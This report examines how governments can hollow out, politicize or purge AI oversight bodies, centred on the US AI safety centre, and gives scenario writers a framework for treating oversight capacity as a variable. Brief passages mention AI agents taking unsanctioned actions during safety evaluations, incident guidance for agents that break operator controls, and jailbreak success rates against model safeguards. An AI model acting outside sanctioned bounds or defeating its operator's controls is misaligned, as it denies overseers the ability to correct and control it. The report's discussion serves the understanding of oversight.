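# Politicization and purging of AI oversight bodies as a variable in AI scenarios

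## What AI oversight bodies do and why scenarios need them

An AI oversight body is a public body that tests, monitors or regulates artificial intelligence systems, whether or not it can issue binding orders. Some are older regulators that have added AI to their existing duties. Others are AI safety institutes, the first of which Britain and the United States set up in late 2023 to examine the most capable AI models. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. After that order, in autumn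 2026, the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses "the US centre" for the institute under all three names.

An AI oversight body needs staff, money, computers, access to AI models and permission to speak. A government can withdraw any of these without changing the law, so scenario writers who look only at a country's AI laws may misjudge what its officials would notice or be able to do.

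### Access, tests and reports

A safety institute first needs access to a model. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can download them without permission. Otherwise the institute depends on the developer, and the depth of access varies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. They do this because a finished product will usually refuse to help with a weapon, and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

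Oversight bodies also test AI models. The US centre concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A typical example of its work is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Evaluators judged the model's overall ability to be close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On those measures, Z.ai was about six months behind American developers in overall ability and four months behind in cyber ability.

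The accompanying summary by NIST (2026) plots models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. So if one model solves half of a set of tasks (odds of one to one), a model 400 points higher should solve about 91 percent of them (ten to one). When the evaluators tried to break its safeguards, GLM-5.2 appeared harder to "jailbreak" (prompt into ignoring its restrictions) than the other Chinese open-weight models they had examined, but anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can bypass the safeguards.

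Institutes sometimes test models together. In July 2026 the US centre and its British counterpart examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quoted this result in a letter to the commerce secretary. Testing can itself go wrong. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites nineteen events, across ten of the British institute's evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action.

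The results can go to the developer, to the rest of the government or to the public. A developer that gets them early can fix the model before release. Inside the US government, evaluators from several agencies give feedback through a task force that the centre convenes, and the testing agreements allow for work in classified settings. Everyone else relies on published results. After reports in June 2026 that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings, Budd (2026), a US senator, wrote to the White House that published findings help later researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

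Public results also give readers a comparison for what companies publish about each other. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported that attackers could bypass the safeguards of a rival's model between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that finding. The US centre, which sells no model, had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities twelve days earlier.

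Besides testing, institutes write down methods for others to use. The US centre wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices for cases where an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and breaks its operator's controls. The practices include technical controls, monitoring, shutdown and notifying the government. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened for comment a draft on measuring "uplift", roughly how much an AI system changes what a person can accomplish.

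### Evaluators and regulators

None of this work requires the power to give orders. An evaluator measures a system and reports what it found, while a regulator can demand documents, impose a fine or keep a product off the market. One agency may do both jobs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets national safety standards.

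The US centre has only the first half of that arrangement. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in May 2025 that the government should be a place where models are checked, but "we're not going to regulate it".

Other governments have mostly made the same choice. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no frontier AI developer. Almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on its findings. Only 22 percent of the provisions they catalogued are in binding law, and outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample imposes binding evaluation requirements on model developers.

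An AI evaluator that cannot punish companies has an effect only if others act on its findings. A developer might fix the fault, a minister might intervene, or a customer might read the report and buy a different product. Companies may be more willing to show unfinished models to an evaluator without that power, but they can also stop showing them.

### The US centre and its voluntary agreements

Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. The institute was to carry out the duties that President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that week, gave to the Commerce Department. The department's founding announcement (2023) listed the institute's planned work, which included standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards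 for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments where researchers could study emerging risks.

The institute took its practice of voluntary cooperation with industry from its home, NIST, which has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years. Congress set aside only $10 million for the institute in fiscal year 2024, as Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* records. ABC News gave the same annual figure in November 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The Department of Commerce announced the U.S. institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

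In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute reached its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

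The agreements remained in place after the change of administration and the centre's first change of name, which left it inside NIST, as Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, told the agency's advisory committee. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed in May 2026, by which time the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Much of what the centre can do with unreleased models therefore depends on the continued goodwill of five companies.

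### Authority, capacity and independence

*Formal authority* is what a law or executive order allows or requires a body to do. For example, a statute might let an agency postpone the release of a dangerous model for ninety days.

*Capacity* is what the body can do in practice with its staff, money, skills and access to models. An institute that can test a new model for biological risks within two weeks has a capacity that an institute with no biologists lacks.

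*Independence* is the extent to which a body reaches its findings and decisions without direction from politicians or the firms it examines. An institute shows independence when it publishes an unwelcome result about the country's largest AI company without asking a minister or the company for permission.

*Hollowing out* happens when an oversight body loses capacity but keeps its formal authority. For example, an agency is hollowed out if it loses nine of its ten inspectors but still has a legal duty to inspect every advanced model.

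*Politicization* means making staffing, findings or decisions depend on political loyalty or advantage instead of professional judgment. A minister's office politicizes an evaluation when it holds back an awkward test result until after an election.

A *purge* is the removal of staff or leaders for political reasons, as distinct from ordinary turnover or budget cuts. Collin Burns led the US centre for four days in April 2026 before he was removed. Khanna writes that many people believe the motive was hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. If that was the motive, his removal was a purge.

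The "if" in that last example is unavoidable, because whether something is a purge depends on motive, which outsiders rarely see. Capacity is easier to observe, since staff, evaluations and computers can all be counted, at least in principle. These changes can also happen separately. An institute can be hollowed out without any political interference if AI companies pay its best people three times as much. And a body may lose independence while it gains capacity. After news emerged in autumn 2026 that officials at the US centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, critics feared altered or muted findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

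### Scenarios, variables and axes

A scenario is an account of how the future could unfold from stated assumptions, with each step following plausibly from the one before. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability and a date. "There is a 30 percent chance that the US centre will have more than a hundred staff at the end of 2028" is a forecast, and anyone can check the outcome in January 2029. A scenario might instead start from the assumption that at the end of 2028 AI systems do most AI research and the centre has twelve staff, then describe what happens when a company trains a model that can break into power grids. The scenario can be useful even if its assumptions never come true, provided that the later steps follow from them. Some authors attach probabilities to their scenarios, which makes those scenarios partly forecasts.

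A scenario variable is an uncertain factor that takes different values in different scenarios. The speed of AI progress is a common one, with values such as "slow" and "fast". An axis is a variable that the author uses to organise the whole set of scenarios. If the axes are the speed of progress and the capacity of oversight bodies, and each has two values, there are four scenarios.

Each additional two-valued axis doubles the number of stories in a set of scenarios. Three axes produce eight stories and five produce thirty-two, which is more than anyone will write or read. Authors therefore have to leave most uncertain factors in the background or let them follow from the few axes they have chosen. A factor should be an axis only if it could plausibly go either way and changing it would change how the story ends.

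We can check whether oversight capacity passes that test by comparing two imaginary countries, Corvia and Talland, that have identical AI laws. A company must give any advanced model to the national institute thirty days before release. The institute must test it for biological and cyber dangers, and the minister may postpone the release if the institute reports one. Each country has one leading AI company, and the two companies have built equally capable models.

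Corvia's institute has eighty staff, secure computers and a director. Its testers work on a version of the model without safeguards, and in the second week they find that it can guide an amateur through a step in making a toxin that previously required a trained chemist. They tell the company, which adds a filter and retrains the model. The model passes a retest on day 26, the institute publishes its report, and the model is released on schedule without the minister having to use the power to postpone it.

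Talland's institute has two administrators and a vacant director's post. One administrator sends the company a receipt, but nobody tests the model. Talland's minister has the same power as Corvia's but no finding to act on. When the thirty days run out, the company lawfully releases a model with the same fault that Corvia's testers caught.

On day 31 neither institute has an outstanding objection on file, so both countries follow the same path in a scenario that records only "mandatory testing before release." The scenario's author needs a second variable, for capacity, to tell them apart.

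That variable's effect on the ending depends on further assumptions. If Talland's company has excellent testers of its own, they may find the fault, and the empty office does little harm. If Talland only imports Corvia's model, it also gets Corvia's repairs, so capacity should matter most in the countries where companies build the leading models. It also matters why the office is empty. A budget squeeze may end with the next budget, whereas a government that wanted the office empty will probably keep it that way, so an author whose story runs for several years has to decide which happened in Talland.

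### Main dates of the US centre, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Kamala Harris announces the AI Safety Institute (AISI) | Infosecurity Magazine |
| February 2024 | Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo names Elizabeth Kelly first director | Department of Commerce |
| 29 August 2024 | AISI announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | NIST |
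| June 2025 | AISI becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Burkhardt |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns loses the director's post after four days; Chris Fall takes over | Khanna |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 assigns classified tests of models' cyber abilities to other agencies | Budd |
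| 9 June 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that the White House is reining in CAISI | Budd |
| 17 July 2026 | CAISI releases its assessment of GLM-5.2 | NIST |
| July 2026 | Chris Fall resigns; NIST director Arvind Raman becomes acting director | Khanna |
| 17 September 2026 | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities | Fasano and colleagues |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | ABC News |
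| October 2026 | CAISSI and two security agencies issue voluntary guidance on AI incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| 8 November 2026 | The Associated Press reports that CAISSI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office | ABC News |
| 24 November 2026 | CAISSI opens draft guidance on measuring uplift for public comment | NIST |

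## How a government can weaken an agency without changing its law

Without asking Congress, an American president could leave an agency like Talland's institute, with its legal duties intact and nobody to perform them. Mick Mulvaney partly did this at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010 to police lenders. Mulvaney had sponsored a bill to abolish the bureau when he was a congressman, and President Trump made him its acting director in late 2017. According to *Administrative Sabotage* (Noll 2022), he requested no money for the bureau's operations, assigned political appointees to shadow career managers protected by civil service law, and cancelled or delayed major rules on payday lending and overdraft fees. The bureau lost at least 129 of its 1,600 employees in thirteen months, though it still had a legal duty to enforce eighteen consumer finance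 laws.

### Nine levers

| Lever | Who pulls it | How fast it works | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking an executive order | President | Same day | Congress, by passing a law |
| Reorganising a department | Agency head | Weeks or months | Congress, where a law fixes the structure |
| Freezing hiring | President or agency head | Starts at once, bites as people leave | Congress, through spending laws |
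| Dismissing probationary staff | Agency head | Days | Courts, often too late |
| Formal layoffs | Agency head | About two months after the plan is ready | Courts and Congress |
| Withholding money | President's budget office | At once | Congress, its auditors and courts |
| Leaving posts vacant | President or agency head | Starts when someone leaves | Almost nobody |
| Reclassifying civil servants | President and personnel office | Months or years | Courts, Congress or the next president |
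| Removing commissioners | President | Same day | Almost nobody since June 2026, outside a few exceptions |

A president can revoke an earlier executive order with a signature. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had given the AI Safety Institute much of its early work. Congress and the courts rarely interfere with executive orders. Noll cites the political scientist William Howell, who found that fewer than 3 percent of the orders issued in the quarter-century after 1972 drew any critical attention from Congress. Judges sided with the president in 83 percent of the court challenges Howell collected.

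An agency head can usually decide where an office sits and whom it reports to. Moving an office can drive out its staff, though managers also do it for good reasons. Mulvaney, who also ran the White House budget office, boasted to donors that moving an Agriculture Department office from Washington to Kansas City had forced a wave of retirements. When the Bureau of Land Management asked staff to move from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado, more than 87 percent resigned or retired.

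A hiring freeze weakens an agency gradually. If an institute of 80 people loses a fifth of its staff each year and replaces nobody, it has 64 people after one year and 41 after three. Trump froze most federal civilian hiring on 20 January 2025 and extended the freeze twice. The civil service already had trouble recruiting. Barrett (2026) argues in *Federal Hiring Dysfunction and the Self-Shrinking Skew* that half a century of remodelling agencies along corporate lines had depleted the workforce and weakened oversight. Understaffing alone is therefore poor evidence that a president set out to weaken an agency.

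Probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two in a job, can appeal against dismissal only on narrow grounds, and a young agency has many of them. If an institute did most of its hiring in 2024, most of its staff were still on probation in early 2025, when the government dismissed thousands of probationary employees, including some at NIST. In September 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government's personnel office had unlawfully directed the dismissals. He did not order agencies to reinstate the employees, partly because many had found other work.

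Formal layoffs, which the government calls reductions in force, come with more rules. Agencies normally have to give sixty days' written notice and rank employees by type of appointment, military service, length of service and performance. The ranking tends to protect people who have been there longest, so AI specialists have less protection if they were hired most recently. In May 2025 a judge blocked Trump's order for large-scale layoffs across the government, but the Supreme Court let the plans go ahead in July.

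Congress appropriates money, but the White House budget office controls its release. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and may hold the money for 45 days while Congress decides. In August 2025, Trump asked to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ended. The Supreme Court let him withhold most of it.

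A hostile administration can also use an agency's budget to shrink the agency. In 2017 the White House proposed cutting the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by a fifth. Congress instead raised the agency's funding by about 9 percent, but the administration used the appropriation to pay employees to leave. Nearly 1,600 had left by September 2018, including some of the most senior scientists, according to reporting that Noll cites. Small offices inside large agencies are also vulnerable because, when Congress gives the parent agency a lump sum, courts will not review how its managers divide it.

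A president can weaken an agency simply by leaving its posts empty. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed civil servants, lost its quorum (the minimum number of members it needs to decide a case) in January 2017, and Trump nominated nobody for fourteen months. During that time the board could not rule on dismissals anywhere in the government. A president can also fill a senior post with an acting head without a Senate vote. The law limits such appointments to 210 days, but a president can extend them for years by sending nominations to the Senate.

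A government can make civil servants easier to dismiss by reclassifying their posts. Most career employees have a right to notice, reasons and an appeal when an agency dismisses them. In October 2020 Trump created Schedule F, a category for career posts that influence policy, whose holders would lose those rights. Biden abolished it three months later. Trump revived it in January 2025 under the name Schedule Policy/Career, and the personnel office completed the necessary rule in February 2026, estimating that it would cover about 50,000 posts. Whether it covers AI oversight staff depends largely on how officials interpret "policy". An engineer who runs tests on an AI model would seem to fall outside the category, while a colleague who drafts guidance on which results count as dangerous might fall inside it.

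### Trump v. Slaughter

Members of regulatory commissions used to be among the hardest officials for a president to remove. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, has five members with seven-year terms. By statute, a president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

In January 2025 the commission had three Democratic members and two Republicans. Trump named a new chair on his first day. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, leaving two members from each party. In March he dismissed the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution gave him the authority to remove them, but he did not accuse them of any of the statute's grounds for removal.

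Slaughter sued and won in the district court because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent about an earlier FTC member. In that case, the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from removal on the theory that their work was partly judicial and partly legislative. The Supreme Court suspended the district court's order in Slaughter's case, took up her case, and ruled against her by six votes to three on 29 June 2026.

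The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled what remained of the old precedent. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone else who uses it acts on the president's behalf and the president must be able to remove them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, and the majority classed all of this as executive work.

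Dozens of other agencies have similar statutory protections, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes as now on "precarious legal footing". Trump had already dismissed Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). *A President Unbound*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, reads the ruling as an endorsement of "unitary executive theory", the view that all executive power belongs to the president, but concedes that nobody yet knows how far that reaches.

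The Federal Reserve is the main exception so far. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's attempt to dismiss one of its governors. The Congressional Research Service says the justices upheld the governors' legal protection, but the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls the ruling narrow and says the government had failed to let the governor argue her case. In her dissent in *Slaughter*, Justice Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

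The ruling also left open whether Congress can still give secure terms to the members of a commission that only tests AI models and publishes the results, which matters more for AI. Congress might be able to, because the Supreme Court majority contrasted the power to sue companies with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier decision had treated as helping Congress do its own work. Congress probably could not do the same for the members of a commission that can block a release. Secure terms for commissioners would not help the US centre, because it has none and sits inside a department whose secretary the president can fire at will.

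In June 2025, without waiting for the ruling, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and regulates their safety. The commission's statute gave the same three grounds for removal. Hanson said that the president had acted without cause and contrary to law, while the White House said that organisations work better when their leaders pursue the same goals. The commission lost one of its five members, so its capacity hardly changed, but the dismissal threatens its independence because the remaining members now know that a president may dismiss them over a disagreement.

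### Theories of deliberate weakening

Legal scholars had described most of these methods before 2025. In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) distinguish two ways a president can reduce regulation. "Substantive" deregulation repeals or weakens particular rules. Officials usually have to do this in public, opponents can challenge it in court, and the next administration can reverse it fairly easily. "Structural" deregulation weakens an agency's ability to do its work by undermining its staffing, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation. An administration might leave senior posts empty, ignore the agency's experts or overload its staff with busywork. Freeman and Jacobs call the result "death by a thousand cuts" because no single step looks serious enough to fight over. They find examples under Nixon, Reagan and Trump.

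Noll defines administrative sabotage as an agency's deliberate attempt to kill or nullify a programme that Congress has told it to run. Killing a programme removes its legal force, while nullifying it leaves the law in place without any practical effect. Suppose Congress tells the tax authority to audit ten thousand rich taxpayers a year. Officials who do not bother are slacking, but if they also dismiss everyone who knows how to carry out the audits, they are committing sabotage, because a later director who wants to resume will have nobody to do the work.

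Both accounts consider whether a reform had an honest purpose, but Freeman and Jacobs's category covers only attacks on capacity, while Noll's also includes rules. One of his examples of a tool of sabotage is a 2018 regulation that reopened the market to thin health insurance plans, which Obama's health law had tried to exclude. Freeman and Jacobs would presumably call that substantive deregulation. Noll's definition, like that of a purge, depends on motive, but officials can nearly always supply a technical reason for a staff cut, and judges generally presume that the reason is genuine.

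Bauer and Becker (2020), in *Democratic backsliding, populism, and public administration*, compare what populist leaders in different countries want from the state. They distinguish four strategies and give an example of each: Viktor Orbán captured the bureaucracy in Hungary, Alberto Fujimori dismantled it in Peru, Donald Trump sabotaged it in the United States, and Christoph Blocher reformed it in Switzerland. They argue that such leaders contribute to democratic decline by pursuing an anti-pluralist agenda, which leaves little room for legitimate opposition.

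The American theories handle capture less well than the other strategies. A government that captures an AI institute might double its budget and hire excellent engineers, then expect them to approve every model from a friendly company. Judged by its staff numbers, the institute would look healthy. (Noll uses "capture" differently, to mean a regulated industry bending its regulator to its own interests.) A scenario writer who records only whether an oversight body is strong or weak would classify the captured institute with Corvia's.

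### Why a statute helps, and where it fails

Both American theories involve comparing an administration's conduct with a law. Freeman and Jacobs write about agencies that can no longer carry out their statutory mandate, and Noll writes about programmes that Congress enacted. The US centre fits neither theory very well because the Biden administration founded it by executive action. Bills in Congress would give it a statutory basis, but without one, a president who closed the centre would not break a founding statute.

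The commerce secretary can rename the centre, change its tasks or merge it with another office by internal decision. No law fixes its director's term or lists the tests it must perform, so a company or citizen who wanted the testing to continue would have little basis for a lawsuit. General rules on civil service employment and spending still apply, but they protect employees and appropriations rather than the centre's mission.

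An agency created by statute is much harder to abolish, because both houses of Congress must pass the repeal and even a programme's critics may not want to vote openly to take away its benefits. Noll argues that this difficulty drives presidents to sabotage agencies instead, since they can often get from an agency head what they could not get from Congress. A founding law may therefore protect an agency from abolition while making attacks on its capacity more attractive.

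The CFPB's funding shows how a protection can fail. Congress let the bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget process. This worked as long as the director wanted the money, but Mulvaney asked for none. The same law lets the director decide how many people the bureau employs.

General laws on the civil service, vacancies and withheld funds have similar gaps, and Freeman and Jacobs conclude that presidents can get around all of them. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts personnel and management decisions from its rule-making requirements, and courts do not treat the president as an "agency" under it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could bar a commission from acting without a quorum, which would give the Senate some leverage because it could refuse to confirm new members. But after *Slaughter* a president can dismiss enough members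 to break the quorum, leaving the commission unable to act.

In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, four in five of the bodies with AI duties hold mandates that predate general-purpose AI. An older body, such as a data protection authority or product safety office, may have a secure legal position and decades of history, but its AI unit may have neither. A minister could probably close the unit without amending the body's founding law.

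### The case for presidential control

Voters elect a president partly to change what agencies do. If officials can carry on with the previous administration's plans, an election changes less than voters were promised. The Supreme Court majority describes a chain in which officials answer to the president and the president answers to the public. It quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that an executive of several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because nobody can tell whom to blame. The majority also doubts that independent agencies are independent in practice, since an agency free of the president often defers to Congress instead.

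The argument applies equally to AI testing, because nobody elected the testers. Suppose the staff of an institute think biased hiring software is the most important problem, but voters choose a government that campaigned on the risk of biological weapons. The new minister ought to be able to redirect the work and replace a director who refuses. Civil servants can obstruct too. Before Noll borrowed the word "sabotage", political scientists had used it for bureaucrats who deliberately undermine their superiors' policies. AI also changes much faster than Congress legislates, so a government that needed a new statute for every change of priority would always be late.

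Noll replies that serious defenders of presidential control want it so that the president can carry out the laws faithfully, which does not justify wrecking a programme those laws created. He also denies that a president represents voters better than Congress does, because Congress as a whole represents practically the same people and a candidate can win the presidency with the support of as little as 25 percent of the electorate. Both replies are strong in defence of the CFPB but much weaker for the US centre, because Congress has not enacted a programme for the president to wreck. A president who closed the centre openly, and took the blame if something went wrong, would be exercising control that voters can judge.

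Quietly running down an agency's capacity is harder to justify on democratic grounds than redirecting it, even where no statute forbids it. If one election can redirect an agency, the next should be able to redirect it again, but running down the agency in effect lets one set of voters limit what the next can get. Freeman and Jacobs point out that a successor who inherits a gutted agency has to spend time rebuilding before governing. After the Agriculture Department moved its offices, a House committee concluded that replacing the lost knowledge would take years.

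Bednar (2025) argues that as a president gains more control over an agency, the agency may struggle to hire experienced experts, which leaves the president less able to carry out any policy. AI institutes are probably more exposed to this problem than most agencies, since private companies already want the same people and pay them more.

Loyalty dismissals are a further step. The accountability argument justifies removing people who make choices on the president's behalf, as an institute's director does when setting priorities. A chemist who measures whether a model can help an amateur make a toxin should get the same answer under any president, so her politics have no bearing on how well she does the job. Trump's own order on Schedule Policy/Career is partly consistent with this, because it requires employees to faithfully implement the administration's policies but not to support the president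 personally or politically. A manager who dismissed the chemist over an old campaign donation would therefore be breaking the administration's stated rule. But if her post had been moved into Schedule Policy/Career, she would have no ordinary appeal in which to prove that the official reason was false. *Slaughter* does not settle her position, since the Congressional Research Service lists civil servants' job protection among the questions that the ruling may have reopened.

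Altering a finding fails the accountability test altogether. Noll describes an EPA report on fracking (extracting oil and gas by fracturing rock) that political appointees edited to say the practice had no "widespread systemic" impacts on drinking water. Similarly, a minister might receive a test result showing that a new AI model can help build a weapon. She could decide that the benefits justify releasing it anyway, and voters could punish her if she turned out to be wrong. If she has the result rewritten instead, voters will think the model passed its test and have no decision to hold against her. Hamilton's complaint about concealed faults applies to her exactly. She might have a respectable reason to keep the details secret for a while, for instance if they would help someone build the weapon, but she could do that without falsifying the result.

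## Cutting staff and money

Cutting an oversight body's staff or budget reduces the number of findings it can produce in future but doesn't change its past ones. The body often loses more people than are dismissed, because dismissals prompt others to leave. The loss can also be much smaller than the first headlines suggest, as at NIST in 2025.

### Who leaves first

The newest employees are usually cut first because they have the least protection. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were still on probation in February 2025, fifteen months after its founding, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). Permanent employees may not be safe either. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that a union representative at the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, accused managers of illegally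 returning some permanent employees to probation before that year's layoffs.

After layoffs, specialists with outside offers tend to resign. An evaluator who could double her salary at an AI company may have stayed for the mission and the job security, and a round of layoffs makes her doubt both. Buyouts encourage such people to go, because they are worth most to those who can find another job quickly. In early 2025 the government offered employees their pay and benefits until September if they resigned, and about 75,000 reportedly accepted, according to AIP. A buyout is gentler than a layoff, but managers have less say over who leaves.

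The people who stay get less done. They take over their former colleagues' work, update their CVs and put off studies they might not be around to finish. If 40 people each lose half a day a week to this, the agency loses the equivalent of another four full-time staff. Companies that deal with the agency may also no longer know whom to call.

### The 2025 cuts at NIST

On 19 February 2025, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS programme, which subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing. It described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported up to roughly 500 dismissals and said officials had not settled the final number, although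 some employees had already received verbal notice. NIST had about 3,400 employees, so it stood to lose about one in seven.

On 3 March the government dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff. Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) likewise counted more than 70. The actual dismissals therefore came to about 15 percent of the planned number, and if the report about technical staff is right, the people who tested AI models kept their jobs. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* described the institute as having narrowly dodged major cuts by DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led. (The name in that headline was an early draft. The institute became CAISI instead.)

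The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, though a scenario writer who relied on the February reports would have estimated the institute's capacity at close to zero.

The institute did lose people in other ways. Its founding director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private organisation. Neither exit looks like a purge on the public evidence, since Kelly had been an adviser in Biden's White House and such people often leave when the presidency changes hands. But when news of the planned cuts broke, neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head to argue for it. By June, departures and a proposed cut to NIST's budget had raised doubts about its capacity, according to CIO Dive, and a technology trade group was asking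 the administration and Congress to give the centre enough resources. In November 2026 ABC News again mentioned departures from the centre but gave no number. The figure of 73 therefore covers only the government's direct dismissals at NIST, and the centre's total losses remain unknown.

The planned cuts may have had little to do with AI policy. Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier and called the agency "an essential hub of knowledge". The administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government, and the AI institute happened to have many of them. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier 2025) argued that the layoffs would probably delay Trump's own AI goals. Cuts made without regard to AI policy can remove as many staff as cuts motivated by hostility to it, but a government has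 more reason to reverse them.

### Ten million dollars a year

The Trump administration inherited the US centre's small budget from the Biden administration. The budget is still $10 million a year, compared with roughly $80 million for the British institute, and inflation has reduced what it can buy.

Suppose each employee costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and office space. The American budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing, while the British one would pay for 200 people and leave $40 million for computing and outside research. A 10 percent cut would also hurt the smaller body more, because the American centre would lose five people, who might be the only ones there who understand biological weapons.

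Saving money is a weak reason to cut a body this small. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, said in 2025 that the savings would be "trivial". OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the oversight body more money, which suggests that at least one major developer does not want a weak evaluator. But a body that depended on companies to lobby for its budget might hesitate to embarrass them.

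### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that legislators would not have to rely on the executive branch for technical advice, and later closed it by ending its funding. The office produced about 750 reports, background papers and other documents over more than two decades. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995), written a few months before the office closed, lists 190 employees and a budget of about $22 million. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* puts the office's final full-year funding at $33.4 million in 2019 prices, more than three times what the US centre receives today.

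Congress eliminated funding for the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 during a wider drive to shrink the government, but it never repealed the statute that created the office. This is an extreme case of hollowing out, because federal departments are still legally required to give the office any information it requests, but it has no staff to make a request.

The office's critics had some reasonable complaints. They thought its reports came too slowly to keep up with legislation and that some were biased. They mainly argued that other organisations already did the same work or could take it over, including the body now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

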